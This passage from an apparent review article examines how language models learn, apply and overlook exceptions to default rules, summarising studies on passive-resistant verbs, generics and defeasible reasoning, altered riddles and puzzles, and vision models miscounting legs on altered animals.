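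Comparing models on the same prompts avoids this problem and shows that the training text made a large difference. Strengthening contexts raised the score above that of the plain statement 62% of the time for the model trained on contexts, but only 3% of the time for the model trained on repetition. Repetition therefore taught the default firmly but left the model almost unable to adjust it. Presenting the stories from easy to hard, which helps people learn categories, gave no clear advantage over shuffling them.

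The model that read only exceptions did worst. Its stories never said that valins are usually poor, because the instructions for generating them ruled that out, so the result shows that a model doesn't learn a rule from its exceptions alone. Mun and colleagues conclude that such text largely erases the default, but this model had no default to erase. It is less clear how exceptions affect a model that has also read the rule, because no model read only the rule and the exceptions, and none read the mixture without the exceptions.

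Adding exceptions to the training text is still probably not enough. In one story, Tara was a valin who wasn't poor. A model could memorise this, and the log-linear law of overshadowing suggests that more statements about Tara would help. But the story doesn't help with other valins, because it doesn't include what made Tara different. At most, the model learns that some valins aren't poor, and its best guess for any valin it can't identify as an exception is still "poor". To do better, it needs either facts about particular valins or text that connects exceptions to something it can recognise, as weakening contexts do.

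The model trained on all five forms from easy to hard produced both kinds of valin, typical and exceptional. It continued "The valins are" with "poor", but when asked to continue a story about a single valin, it wrote about Nira, who had many toys and was not poor. The model trained on repetition described its single valin as poor.

These results may not carry over to large models. The small models wrote poorly, averaging under 5 out of 10 for grammar, and the tests used only a few prompts for each of two categories. The published margins of error reflect how scores varied between saved versions of the same models late in training, not how much they would vary if the models were retrained from different random weights. The tests also measured whether a model adjusts its default to the context, not whether it remembers particular exceptions such as Tara.

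### Verbs that resist the passive

English grammar provides a more encouraging case. Most verbs that take an object can be made passive, so "the boy dropped the cup" becomes "the cup was dropped by the boy". A few verbs, such as "last", can't. English speakers accept "the meeting lasted one hour" but not "one hour was lasted by the meeting". Nobody teaches children this exception, and they can't infer it just from never having heard the sentence. They have probably never heard "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, yet English speakers accept it.

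Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, trained five copies of a small GPT-2 model on 100 million words, roughly as many as an English speaker hears by adolescence. They measured how much less probable each of 28 verbs became in the passive. This "passive drop" had a rank correlation of 0.71 with ratings from 74 people. "Last", "cost" and "resemble" stood out from verbs with similar meanings in both the models' results and the people's ratings. OpenAI's own GPT-2 models were trained on about 80 times as much text but matched people's ratings less closely, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.66.

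The ratio of active to passive uses in the training text correlated only weakly with the model's passive drop, at 0.21. This is only weak support for what linguists call entrenchment, the idea that a learner who often sees a verb in the active and almost never in the passive takes this as evidence that the passive is wrong. The training text contained 5,666 active uses of "last" and four passive ones, enough to count as evidence under this explanation. A handful of uses of "defenestrate" would be too few.

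Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested whether the ratio has any effect by training new models on altered text. In one version, they cut the passive uses of "drop" from 1,146 to 18, which gave it about the same ratio as "last". They did this for 12 pairs of verbs. The acceptability score for the ordinary verb's passive always fell, but in 11 of the 12 pairs it stayed above the score for the passive of the verb it was meant to match. So frequency matters, but the models were using other evidence too.

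One candidate is meaning, since linguists have proposed that verbs go into the passive more easily when they describe something that changes their object, such as "murder" or "rob". When Leong and Linzen put "cost", "resemble" and "last" into sentences that had contained such verbs, the passives of "cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable, but "last" showed no consistent change. They then added an invented verb to the training text, always in the active. Its passive became less acceptable the more often the verb appeared, as entrenchment predicts. But its passive was also slightly less acceptable when the verb had appeared in sentences about affected objects, the opposite of what the theory about meaning predicts. The paper counts this result as support for that theory, but it is better read as weak evidence against it (p = 0.049).

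### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

A proposal about how children learn language gives an exact limit. According to the Tolerance Principle, as *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) states it, a learner applies a rule to new words only if:

e ≤ N/ln N

N is the number of words the rule covers, e is the number of exceptions, and ln is the natural logarithm. A rule that covers 100 words can have up to 21 exceptions, and one that covers 1,000 can have up to 144, so the allowed share of exceptions falls as the rule covers more words. The formula counts each word once, however often people use it, so "children" is one exception to the "-s" plural. Overshadowing, by contrast, depends on the number of statements.

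Experiments in which people learned artificial languages support the Tolerance Principle. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) explains that the principle also implies learning is all or nothing, so a rule either extends to new words or doesn't. Language models seem to learn exceptions to the passive more gradually, since the invented verb's passive became less acceptable as its active uses increased. This doesn't test the principle directly, because the principle is about whether a rule still extends to new words despite all its exceptions, rather than how a model learns one of them.

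### Plurals of invented words

Current models extend rules to new words. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made each word by changing the first consonant of a real one, so "rospital" came from "hospital". BERT failed almost completely. The other models did about as well as people overall, and better in English, where people averaged 85%.

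The English mistakes were of two opposite kinds. Some answers gave "lutys" as the plural of "luty", adding "-s" where English spelling requires "luties". This is overregularisation, the grammatical version of a default answer. Others gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", presumably by analogy with "fungi", which extends an exception to a word that the test treated as regular. People made both mistakes too, and "sungi" is arguably a sensible guess, since "sungus" differs from "fungus" by one letter.

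The test shows that models can extend an exception to similar cases. It can't show whether they remember real exceptions, because every invented word was supposed to be regular. Extending exceptions would help with those that come in families, such as verbs for how long something lasts, but could mislead a model about a carnivore that merely resembles the kinkajou.

### Why these exceptions are easier

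A model sees the verb "last" far more often than it reads about kinkajous. Even a training set of 100 million words contained thousands of uses of "last", each a chance to learn how the verb behaves. Common irregular plurals such as "children" also appear often. Leong and Linzen point out that the ordinary verbs in their main comparison were fairly frequent too, so that comparison doesn't show whether a model would correctly accept the passive of a rare verb like "defenestrate".

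The evidence for the passive exception is also found in nearby words. Leong and Linzen built a much simpler program that predicts each word from the two before it, using only counts of short sequences. Its passive drops still had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings, compared with 0.91 for the language models. Much of the exception can therefore be learned from how rarely sequences such as "was lasted by" occur. Short sequences don't provide enough information to learn what a kinkajou eats if the model has to connect the animal's name with a fact from another document.

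Finally, the test of the passive closely matches the training, since the researchers measured how well the models predicted sentences. Answering a question about the kinkajou requires recalling a fact in a new form, and Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models often fail at this. Models can also make mistakes with grammar when a familiar pattern competes with a rarer use of the same words. Leong and Linzen cite earlier work on machine translation in which models translated the idiom "kick the bucket" literally.

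## Can models reason with rules that allow exceptions?

A model that has learned that birds fly and that penguins don't must still apply the right fact to the bird in the question. The best models of 2024 could usually do this when the prompt stated both facts. Many models were worse at identifying which other cases an exception affects. Some newer models identify a new fact as evidence against a conclusion but keep the conclusion anyway.

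### Why "birds fly" is true

Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics. A generic makes a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most", and it can be true even when some members of the category are exceptions. For example, "birds fly" is true even though penguins, which can't fly, make "all birds fly" false.

Whether people accept a generic such as "birds fly" depends on more than whether it holds for most of the group. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that people accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs. People also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do. One proposal is that people accept this because mosquitoes are more likely than other insects to carry malaria. But people don't accept "bees are sterile", even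 though most bees in a colony are sterile workers, which makes bees more likely than other insects to be sterile.

Other linguists think "birds fly" is true because something about birds, such as working wings, makes them able to fly. On this view, an exception is a bird in which something blocks that cause, such as a penguin, whose wings are too small for its body, or a bird with a broken wing. Linguists haven't settled what makes a generic true, but generics create a difficulty for a model that learns from text because they reveal little about the base rate. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though the default answer would be wrong for about half of all ducks.

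### Reasoning by default

Someone who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. This is default reasoning, which philosophers also call defeasible reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, so a new fact can undo it, which cannot happen in a deductive argument.

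Sometimes two defaults conflict. The Penguin Principle is one of 20 patterns of default reasoning that Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took from earlier research. Its premises are:

- Birds fly.
- Penguins don't fly.
- All penguins are birds.
- Tweety is a penguin, and so a bird.

The right conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly, because the more specific rule takes priority. The third premise makes the rule about penguins more specific. Without a link like that, neither rule has priority. Richard Nixon, for example, was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, these rules don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist.

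Nearly all tests of default reasoning include the exception in the prompt, so they measure whether a model can apply an exception but not whether it would recall one on its own, such as penguins when asked if every bird can fly.

### Twenty patterns and 28 models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test is of this kind. For each pattern, they prepared 20 questions with ordinary words and 20 with invented ones, such as "zarpies". A typical question gave the premises that dogs have a tail and that David is a dog, then asked whether one could reasonably infer that David has a tail. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers scored the answers against experts' judgements in the literature. (Ordinary people don't always agree with the experts. They often hesitate to apply a default to an individual that is already an exception to some other rule.)

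On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and GPT-4 93.5%. Seven of the 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and three scored far below it.

However, a model could beat random guessing without reasoning, because the right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns. Always answering "yes" would score about 80%. Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B scored almost exactly that, so they may have answered "yes" to nearly every question. The two leading Claude models must have done more than that, because even if all their errors had been on questions where the answer was "no", they would have got about four-fifths of those questions right.

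The patterns also varied in difficulty. These are average scores across all 28 models, including the very weak ones:

| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow by default? | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. | Tweety flies. | No | 87% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 81% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a sparrow. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 76% |
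| Birds fly. Whales swim. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes | 73% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. Two blocks, A and B, are heavy, but A may be an exception. | B is on the table. | Yes | 62% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. Two blocks, A and B, are heavy, but A is somewhere else. | B is on the table. | Yes | 59% |

Models did well when told explicitly that Tweety was an exception. They did worst when given an exception irrelevant to the case in question, even though a bias toward answering "yes" would have helped them there. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well below chance on this last pattern.

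The models scored about the same with invented words as with ordinary ones, so they were mostly relying on the premises rather than on information about dogs or birds from their training.

### The fall with step-by-step reasoning

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also told the models to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 points among the 18 models that had scored above 75%. The researchers read three models' wrong answers and found several kinds of error. Some answers treated a generic as a universal statement, so that one exception refuted it. Others accepted only strict deduction, or rejected a generic because the feature might not be common enough. In some, the steps were sound but the final answer contradicted them.

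The change in scores varied widely between models. Yi 34B and two sizes of Llama 2 fell by 33 to 42 points each, and without those three the average fall would have been under 6 points. The two Llama 2 models had started near 80%, so part of their fall may have come from losing a tendency to answer "yes" that the test rewarded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and four models improved, including a version of GPT-4o that gained 17 points. The 28 models included none of the later ones trained to think before answering, so the result may not apply to those.

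### Reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly"

A model that takes "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly" can't account for penguins. To test for this mistake, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked models whether conclusions followed deductively, rather than by default. "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "all cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but not from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". On questions of this form, the models correctly answered "yes" to the version with "all" 75% of the time, but correctly answered "no" to the generic version only 25% of the time.

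They conclude that most models either treat generics as universal or fail to distinguish default from deductive reasoning. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and a tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern, as they acknowledge for some of the questions. Allaway and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: given that sheep have horns and that a "Yeb" is a sheep, those models nearly always treated "a Yeb has horns" as a logical consequence.

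Someone who took "birds fly" to mean that all birds fly would have to give it up on learning that penguins don't. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested whether seven open models from 2023 would give it up. The prompt showed that the model had already agreed that birds fly, added that penguins don't, and asked again whether "birds fly" was true. All seven agreed significantly less often than before. With abstract statements such as "birds have property P", agreement fell to zero for four of them.

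The paper describes this reaction as similar to human reasoning, but it also says that people keep accepting a generic after learning of exceptions, and the models did the opposite. A universal reading doesn't fully explain the results either, because agreement with the abstract statements fell below 20% for five models after an irrelevant sentence, such as one about using hoes to cut grass. Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% even after an example that supported the rule. The models may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The test therefore measures how models react to stated examples, and perhaps to being asked twice, but not whether they recall exceptions.

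### Which cases does an exception affect?

When Allaway and colleagues added to the prompt that sheep whose horns have been removed for safety don't have horns, GPT-3.5's acceptance of "a Yeb has horns" fell from 89% to 12%, and GPT-4's from 99% to 73%. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the Yeb was one of the dehorned sheep, so by default it should still have horns. But the question asked what "logically" followed, and by that standard the models should have rejected the conclusion with or without the exception. People may also assume that a speaker wouldn't mention dehorned sheep without a reason.

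Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, asked a better question for this purpose, which was whether new information made a conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. Their test has about 95,000 questions based on 8,726 generics about animals. In one example, cats sleep in trees, a "Wumox" is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 12 models:

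| Added information | Right answer | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Koalas are not cats but sleep in trees | More likely | 94% | 26% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats but don't sleep in trees | Less likely | 94% | 51% | 78% |
| Cheetahs don't sleep in trees, and the Wumox is a cheetah | Less likely | 100% | 69% | 97% |
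| Dogs are not cats and don't sleep in trees | No impact | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2% | 50% | 100% |

The fourth row is close to the Penguin Principle, and seven of the 12 models scored at least 95% on it, so applying a stated exception to the right animal was fairly easy. But no model did well on every row. The best overall F1 score was about 0.64 out of 1, with the three possible answers weighted equally.

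Some of the high scores may come from a shortcut, because most models were more likely to answer "less likely" when the added information contained the word "not". GPT-4 usually distinguished the cheetahs from the dogs, so it wasn't relying on that word alone, but it overused the answer "no impact".

Some of the official answers are also debatable. On a sample of 390 questions, people agreed with the test's labels 79% of the time, and 96% of the time once the researchers left out the koala and cheetah types. One exception to "moose have teeth" was moose that have lost their teeth, and people may reasonably regard these as irrelevant to other moose.

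### Newer models

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemma 4, in conversations that revealed one fact at a time. All the names were invented, so the models couldn't rely on memory. After each fact, it asked the models whether a conclusion held. In the tests built on chains of default rules, it also asked whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion.

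In those tests, when GPT-5.1 had just answered "yes" and the next fact defeated the conclusion, it gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so 20% of the time, although it correctly labelled 95% of those facts as weakening the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues call this failure to revise an answer confirmation bias. The wording of the tests may explain part of it, since in ordinary English a weakened conclusion can still be true.

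The problem was much smaller when the rules concerned categories and their subcategories, such as birds and penguins, than when they formed chains of defaults. The measure was a model's accuracy on facts that supported its "yes" minus its accuracy on facts that defeated it. For GPT-5.1, this gap was 94 points with chains of defaults and 25 points with categories. For GPT-5-mini, it was 67 points with chains and almost zero with categories. Gemma 4 12B had a gap of only 8 points with chains of defaults, and Qwen3-32B's gap of 67 points nearly disappeared when it could think before answering.

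Finding exceptions is harder than applying them. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave 11 models sets of miniature worlds of about ten objects each, and a default rule that some objects broke. The models had to write one formula that picked out the exceptions in every world, so that the rule held for everything else. Marking every object as an exception would meet this requirement, so the test also counted how many more exceptions a formula marked than necessary.

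For 99% of the 600 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a formula that worked in all the worlds it had seen, but only 62% of its formulas also worked in five new worlds. Grok 4.1 Fast fell less, from 95% to 82%. GPT-5.4 fell from 85% to 25%. Its formulas were about six times as long as Grok's and marked fewer unnecessary exceptions in the worlds it had seen, which suggests that it was often fitting individual cases instead of finding what the exceptions had in common. Batzoglou ran these tests between January and March 2026, so later models may do better.

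A single observation can also leave the scope of an exception unclear. After seeing one penguin fail to fly, someone could make an exception for that penguin, for all penguins or for all birds. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tested six models on 336 tasks based on a database of gene functions, and two solved every task. But only 36 tasks involved adding an exception to a rule, and an exception for the one observed case was enough to pass those. Simple programs also solved all 336, so the perfect scores don't show that the models would choose the right scope.

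### Recalling an exception without a reminder

Of these tests, an older experiment by Allaway and colleagues comes closest to unprompted recall. It drew on research in psychology, which found that people accept the false statement "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. When they have just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs, they still accept it on almost 20% of trials. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralisation effect.

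Allaway and colleagues asked models about 1,000 generics, putting the universal statement and its exceptions in separate prompts. One prompt might ask whether all birds can fly, and another whether it is true that penguins can't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered consistently for 71% of the generics, rejecting the universal statement and accepting the exception. For about another quarter, they accepted both. Not knowing the exception could explain only about 2% of the cases. These models could usually confirm an exception when asked about it directly, but they often failed to consider it when the question didn't mention it.

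That quarter probably overstates the problem. A language model generated the exceptions, and many were cases like birds with a broken wing, which a speaker who says "all birds can fly" may be ignoring. In a separate test, the models suggested five quantifiers to complete a sentence such as "___ birds can fly". Adding an exception to the prompt made GPT-4 suggest "all" or "every" less often, but made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 suggest them more often.

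## Why do models ignore an exception that is in front of them?

Models can give the default answer even when the prompt states the exception or a picture shows it. They often do this when a question closely resembles a famous one, or when a picture shows a familiar animal or object with one detail changed. They seem to do it much less when they only have to put supplied facts into sentences.

### When the prompt and the training disagree

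A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between what a prompt says or shows and what a model learned in training. Two widely used tests create such conflicts on purpose. NQ-Swap takes questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it, and replaces the answer in the passage with another of the same type. If a passage said that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, the altered version might credit Marie Curie. The model has to answer from the passage, so "Fleming" counts as wrong. MemoTrap asks for a well-known saying with a different ending, such as a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". A model that writes "never" fails. (Researchers also use both tests to measure methods that give the prompt more influence over each word a model writes.)

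In both tests, the model should follow the prompt because the instructions require it. Without such instructions, the right choice depends on which source is more reliable. Suppose passages like the one in the prompt are right 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the passage is nearly five times as likely to be right as the memory (0.95 × 0.20 against 0.05 × 0.80). But if the passage gives Lyon as the capital of France, the model should still answer Paris, because its memory of that fact is far more reliable than 80%. A model that always answered from its prompt would repeat any false claim someone pasted into it.

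An exception gives a model less reason to doubt the prompt than a factual contradiction does. If one source credits Curie with penicillin and another credits Fleming, at least one is wrong. But a zoo's feeding sheet that lists fruit for the kinkajou doesn't contradict the rule that carnivores eat meat, because that rule allows exceptions. Similarly, an unusual detail in a patient's notes doesn't contradict what is typical of most patients.

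### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a familiar riddle has lost its trick. In one real riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because Monday follows Sunday. The clever answer about the horse is the default for questions worded like this, and the altered version is an exception.

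The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times. In the prompt, they asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University, and each adult answered six of the questions on paper.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
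| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, while people did much better on them. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake. In 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles, they took the question literally.

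Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest, and without it the average on altered riddles would have been 46%. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model used thinking, but they describe turning it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some thinking by default, that could explain part of its lead.

The researchers tested whether memory of the real riddles caused the errors by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to the original text multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for real riddles and by 0.76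 for altered ones. For a model with an even chance of solving an altered riddle, that increase would lower the chance to about 43%.

The effect of memory is therefore fairly modest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that a model can recall the originals well and still answer the altered versions correctly. The pattern resembles overshadowing, which is more common when two cases share more of their wording. In the altered cowboy riddle, only the word "Monday" shows that the usual answer no longer fits.

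The human scores show that the altered riddles were easy to take literally, but not that people who knew the originals would notice the changes. Only eight of the 600 answers came from someone who already knew the riddle, and the researchers excluded those, so most participants probably had no remembered answer to mislead them.

### Familiar puzzles with a new condition

Models make similar errors on logic puzzles. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. One puzzle has an ant at each corner of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and they avoid a collision only if all three go the same way. That happens in two of the eight combinations, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, every ant goes clockwise, so the probability is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models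 all answered 3/4.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the leading models were almost perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better on the altered ones, but they give no scores for either claim. That makes it hard to tell how much the changes lowered accuracy.

Some models kept the old answer but gave new reasons for it. In a classic riddle, the safest of several rooms is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. An altered version changed this to three days, but one model still chose the room with the lions and said they would be dead or very weak by then.

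Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made their changes even harder to misunderstand. Their PuzzleTrivial test has 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles, with conditions that make the answers trivial. Where a changed puzzle had several plausible answers, they added an instruction, such as to find the simplest valid solution. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle normally asks how many pairs of rabbits there will be if each pair keeps producing another. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. One model that used thinking decided that the infertility must be temporary and worked out the usual sequence.

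These are the scores of four models that could answer with or without thinking:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

The models that did worse with thinking had often noticed the new condition but still answered wrongly. Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the early part of each response took account of the condition. Qwen3-32B's thinking took account of it in 96% of attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended with the right answer. So in most attempts, the model picked up the condition and then dropped or reinterpreted it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how common the problem is in current models.

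### Everyday questions where the usual advice fails

*BrainBench*, which includes questions like the one about the car wash, has 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. Most involve ordinary situations, so the benchmark doesn't depend on famous puzzles. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Looking up a problem online is usually good advice, but it's impossible without a connection.

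Scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without thinking, a large improvement over GPT-4o. Models averaged 40% on both the car wash type and questions about what someone could see from a particular position. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because textbooks often use the same examples to warn readers about it.

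The models' answers also varied between attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 74.3% of attempts, but it answered only 58% of the questions correctly every time. (The paper reports ten attempts per question, though its totals fit three.) A model that sometimes gets a question right probably has the knowledge it needs but doesn't always use it.

The paper describes its questions as trivially easy for people, but it didn't test any people. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model. They may expose a weakness that all the models share, or they may be flawed.

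### Restating facts that seem false

Models are much more reliable when they only have to restate what the prompt says. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models by giving them small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to rewrite as ordinary sentences. Some sets were true, others had the wrong person, place or date, and others used invented names. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The researchers expected more mistakes when the facts contradicted what a model knew.

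The results were almost the same for true, invented and false facts. Kimi K3, the main judge model, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how accurately it conveyed the supplied facts. The average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for false ones. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative changed the overall average by about 0.01.

Even the small difference between true and false facts may come from the judge. On a sample that people also scored, Kimi K3's scores were too high by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for false ones. That 0.19-point gap is larger than the difference between true and false facts in Kimi K3's results. The difference was 0.18 with a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, but its scores matched human scores much less closely. A researcher who used only DeepSeek might have concluded that the models were resisting false information.

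One weakness of the study is that a false statement conflicts with what a model has learned only if the model has learned the true one. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the sets into true, false and invented, the best model was right 54% of the time and the small ones barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. But grouping the results by the models' own classifications also made little difference for the two largest models, which averaged 4.94 for facts they had classified as true and 4.92 for those they had classified as false.

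Models did sometimes give the real version of a famous fact instead of the version in the prompt. For example, one prompt dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. Such cases were too rare to affect the averages much.

The results may differ from those on riddles because the tasks differ. The model has to come up with an answer to the cowboy question, and it can use one it remembers. Restating a date only requires copying, so memory is less likely to interfere. None of these studies compared the two tasks using the same facts, which would test this explanation better.

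### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Vision language models, which accept pictures as well as text, make the same kind of mistake with images. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used image generators to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing five-legged mammals and three-legged birds. They asked five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal number for the animal.

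The same study includes six other tasks:

| What the models had to judge | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Legs on an animal with one too many | 2.1% |
| Rows or columns on a game board with one added or removed | 2.3% |
| Parts of an altered car or shoe logo, such as Adidas with four stripes | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes on a flag with one added or removed | 9.3% |
| Shapes in the one cell that breaks a grid's pattern | 22.4% |
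| Chess pieces with one removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% |

Average accuracy across all seven tasks was 17%, and 76% of the answers matched the default the researchers expected. The average for optical illusions combines 78% accuracy on the original illusions with only 24% on the altered ones, in which, for instance, two circles that usually only look different in size really were different.

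The grids show that a default needn't come from training. The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have memorised them, yet in 56% of their wrong counts the models gave the number that would have continued the pattern in the surrounding cells.

Changing the question didn't help much. When asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal had four legs, the models were right about altered pictures only 25% of the time. Asking them to check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference. Later tests of GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave similarly poor results.

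### Poor eyesight or prior knowledge?

A model might miss a dog's fifth leg because it can't see well enough to count, or because it recognises a dog and gives the usual number. The five models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but this doesn't show that they could see well enough, because they could have answered from memory without counting. Some of the altered pictures were also hard to read, such as those with a small logo on a large car. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

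Vo and colleagues ran a better test on the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers that the rest of the model uses. They trained a simple classifier to count the legs from those numbers, and it was right 95% of the time. The encoder had therefore captured the extra leg, so the error must have arisen later. Outside researchers can't examine commercial models this way, so the finding may not apply to those models.

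Removing the background from the pictures raised the five models' accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of default answers from 76% to 35%. This suggests that the background helped trigger the default. But a picture without a background is also simpler, so the change may have made counting easier.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates the two explanations more clearly. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers were small, so counting was rarely difficult, and they checked that every altered part was clearly visible. Each question gave four numbers to choose from.

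People chose the right number for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. These figures are majority votes among 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so they leave out some individual mistakes. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6% on altered pictures.

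The wrong answers suggest that the models relied on prior knowledge. The usual number made up 77% of their errors, but it would have made up only about a third if they had miscounted and picked one of the three wrong options at random. The models did about as badly when they had to write the number themselves, with 46.8% correct.

Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for what triggered the default answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Blurring can help a model that stops counting once it recognises the animal, but it removes visual information, so it shouldn't help a model whose only problem is difficulty seeing the parts. The gain may have been small because a sharp picture of a bird's leg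 still shows that the animal is a bird.

The researchers also found that the models' internal attention to the ears or legs in question was lower when the models answered with the usual number. Increasing that attention reduced the errors, so the models apparently had at least some of the visual information they needed but used it too little.

How well models can see the picture still matters. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when there were two parts to count and 20% when there were seven or more. Models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22–36% when there were extra parts, presumably because a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one.

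The two image studies found different effects of model size. In *CounterCount*, the larger models in most open families made fewer default errors, but Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two older families made more. Comparing the two studies' scores also can't show how much models have improved since 2025, because an extra head on a giraffe, one of the changes in *CounterCount*, is much easier to notice than an extra leg on a dog.

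### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

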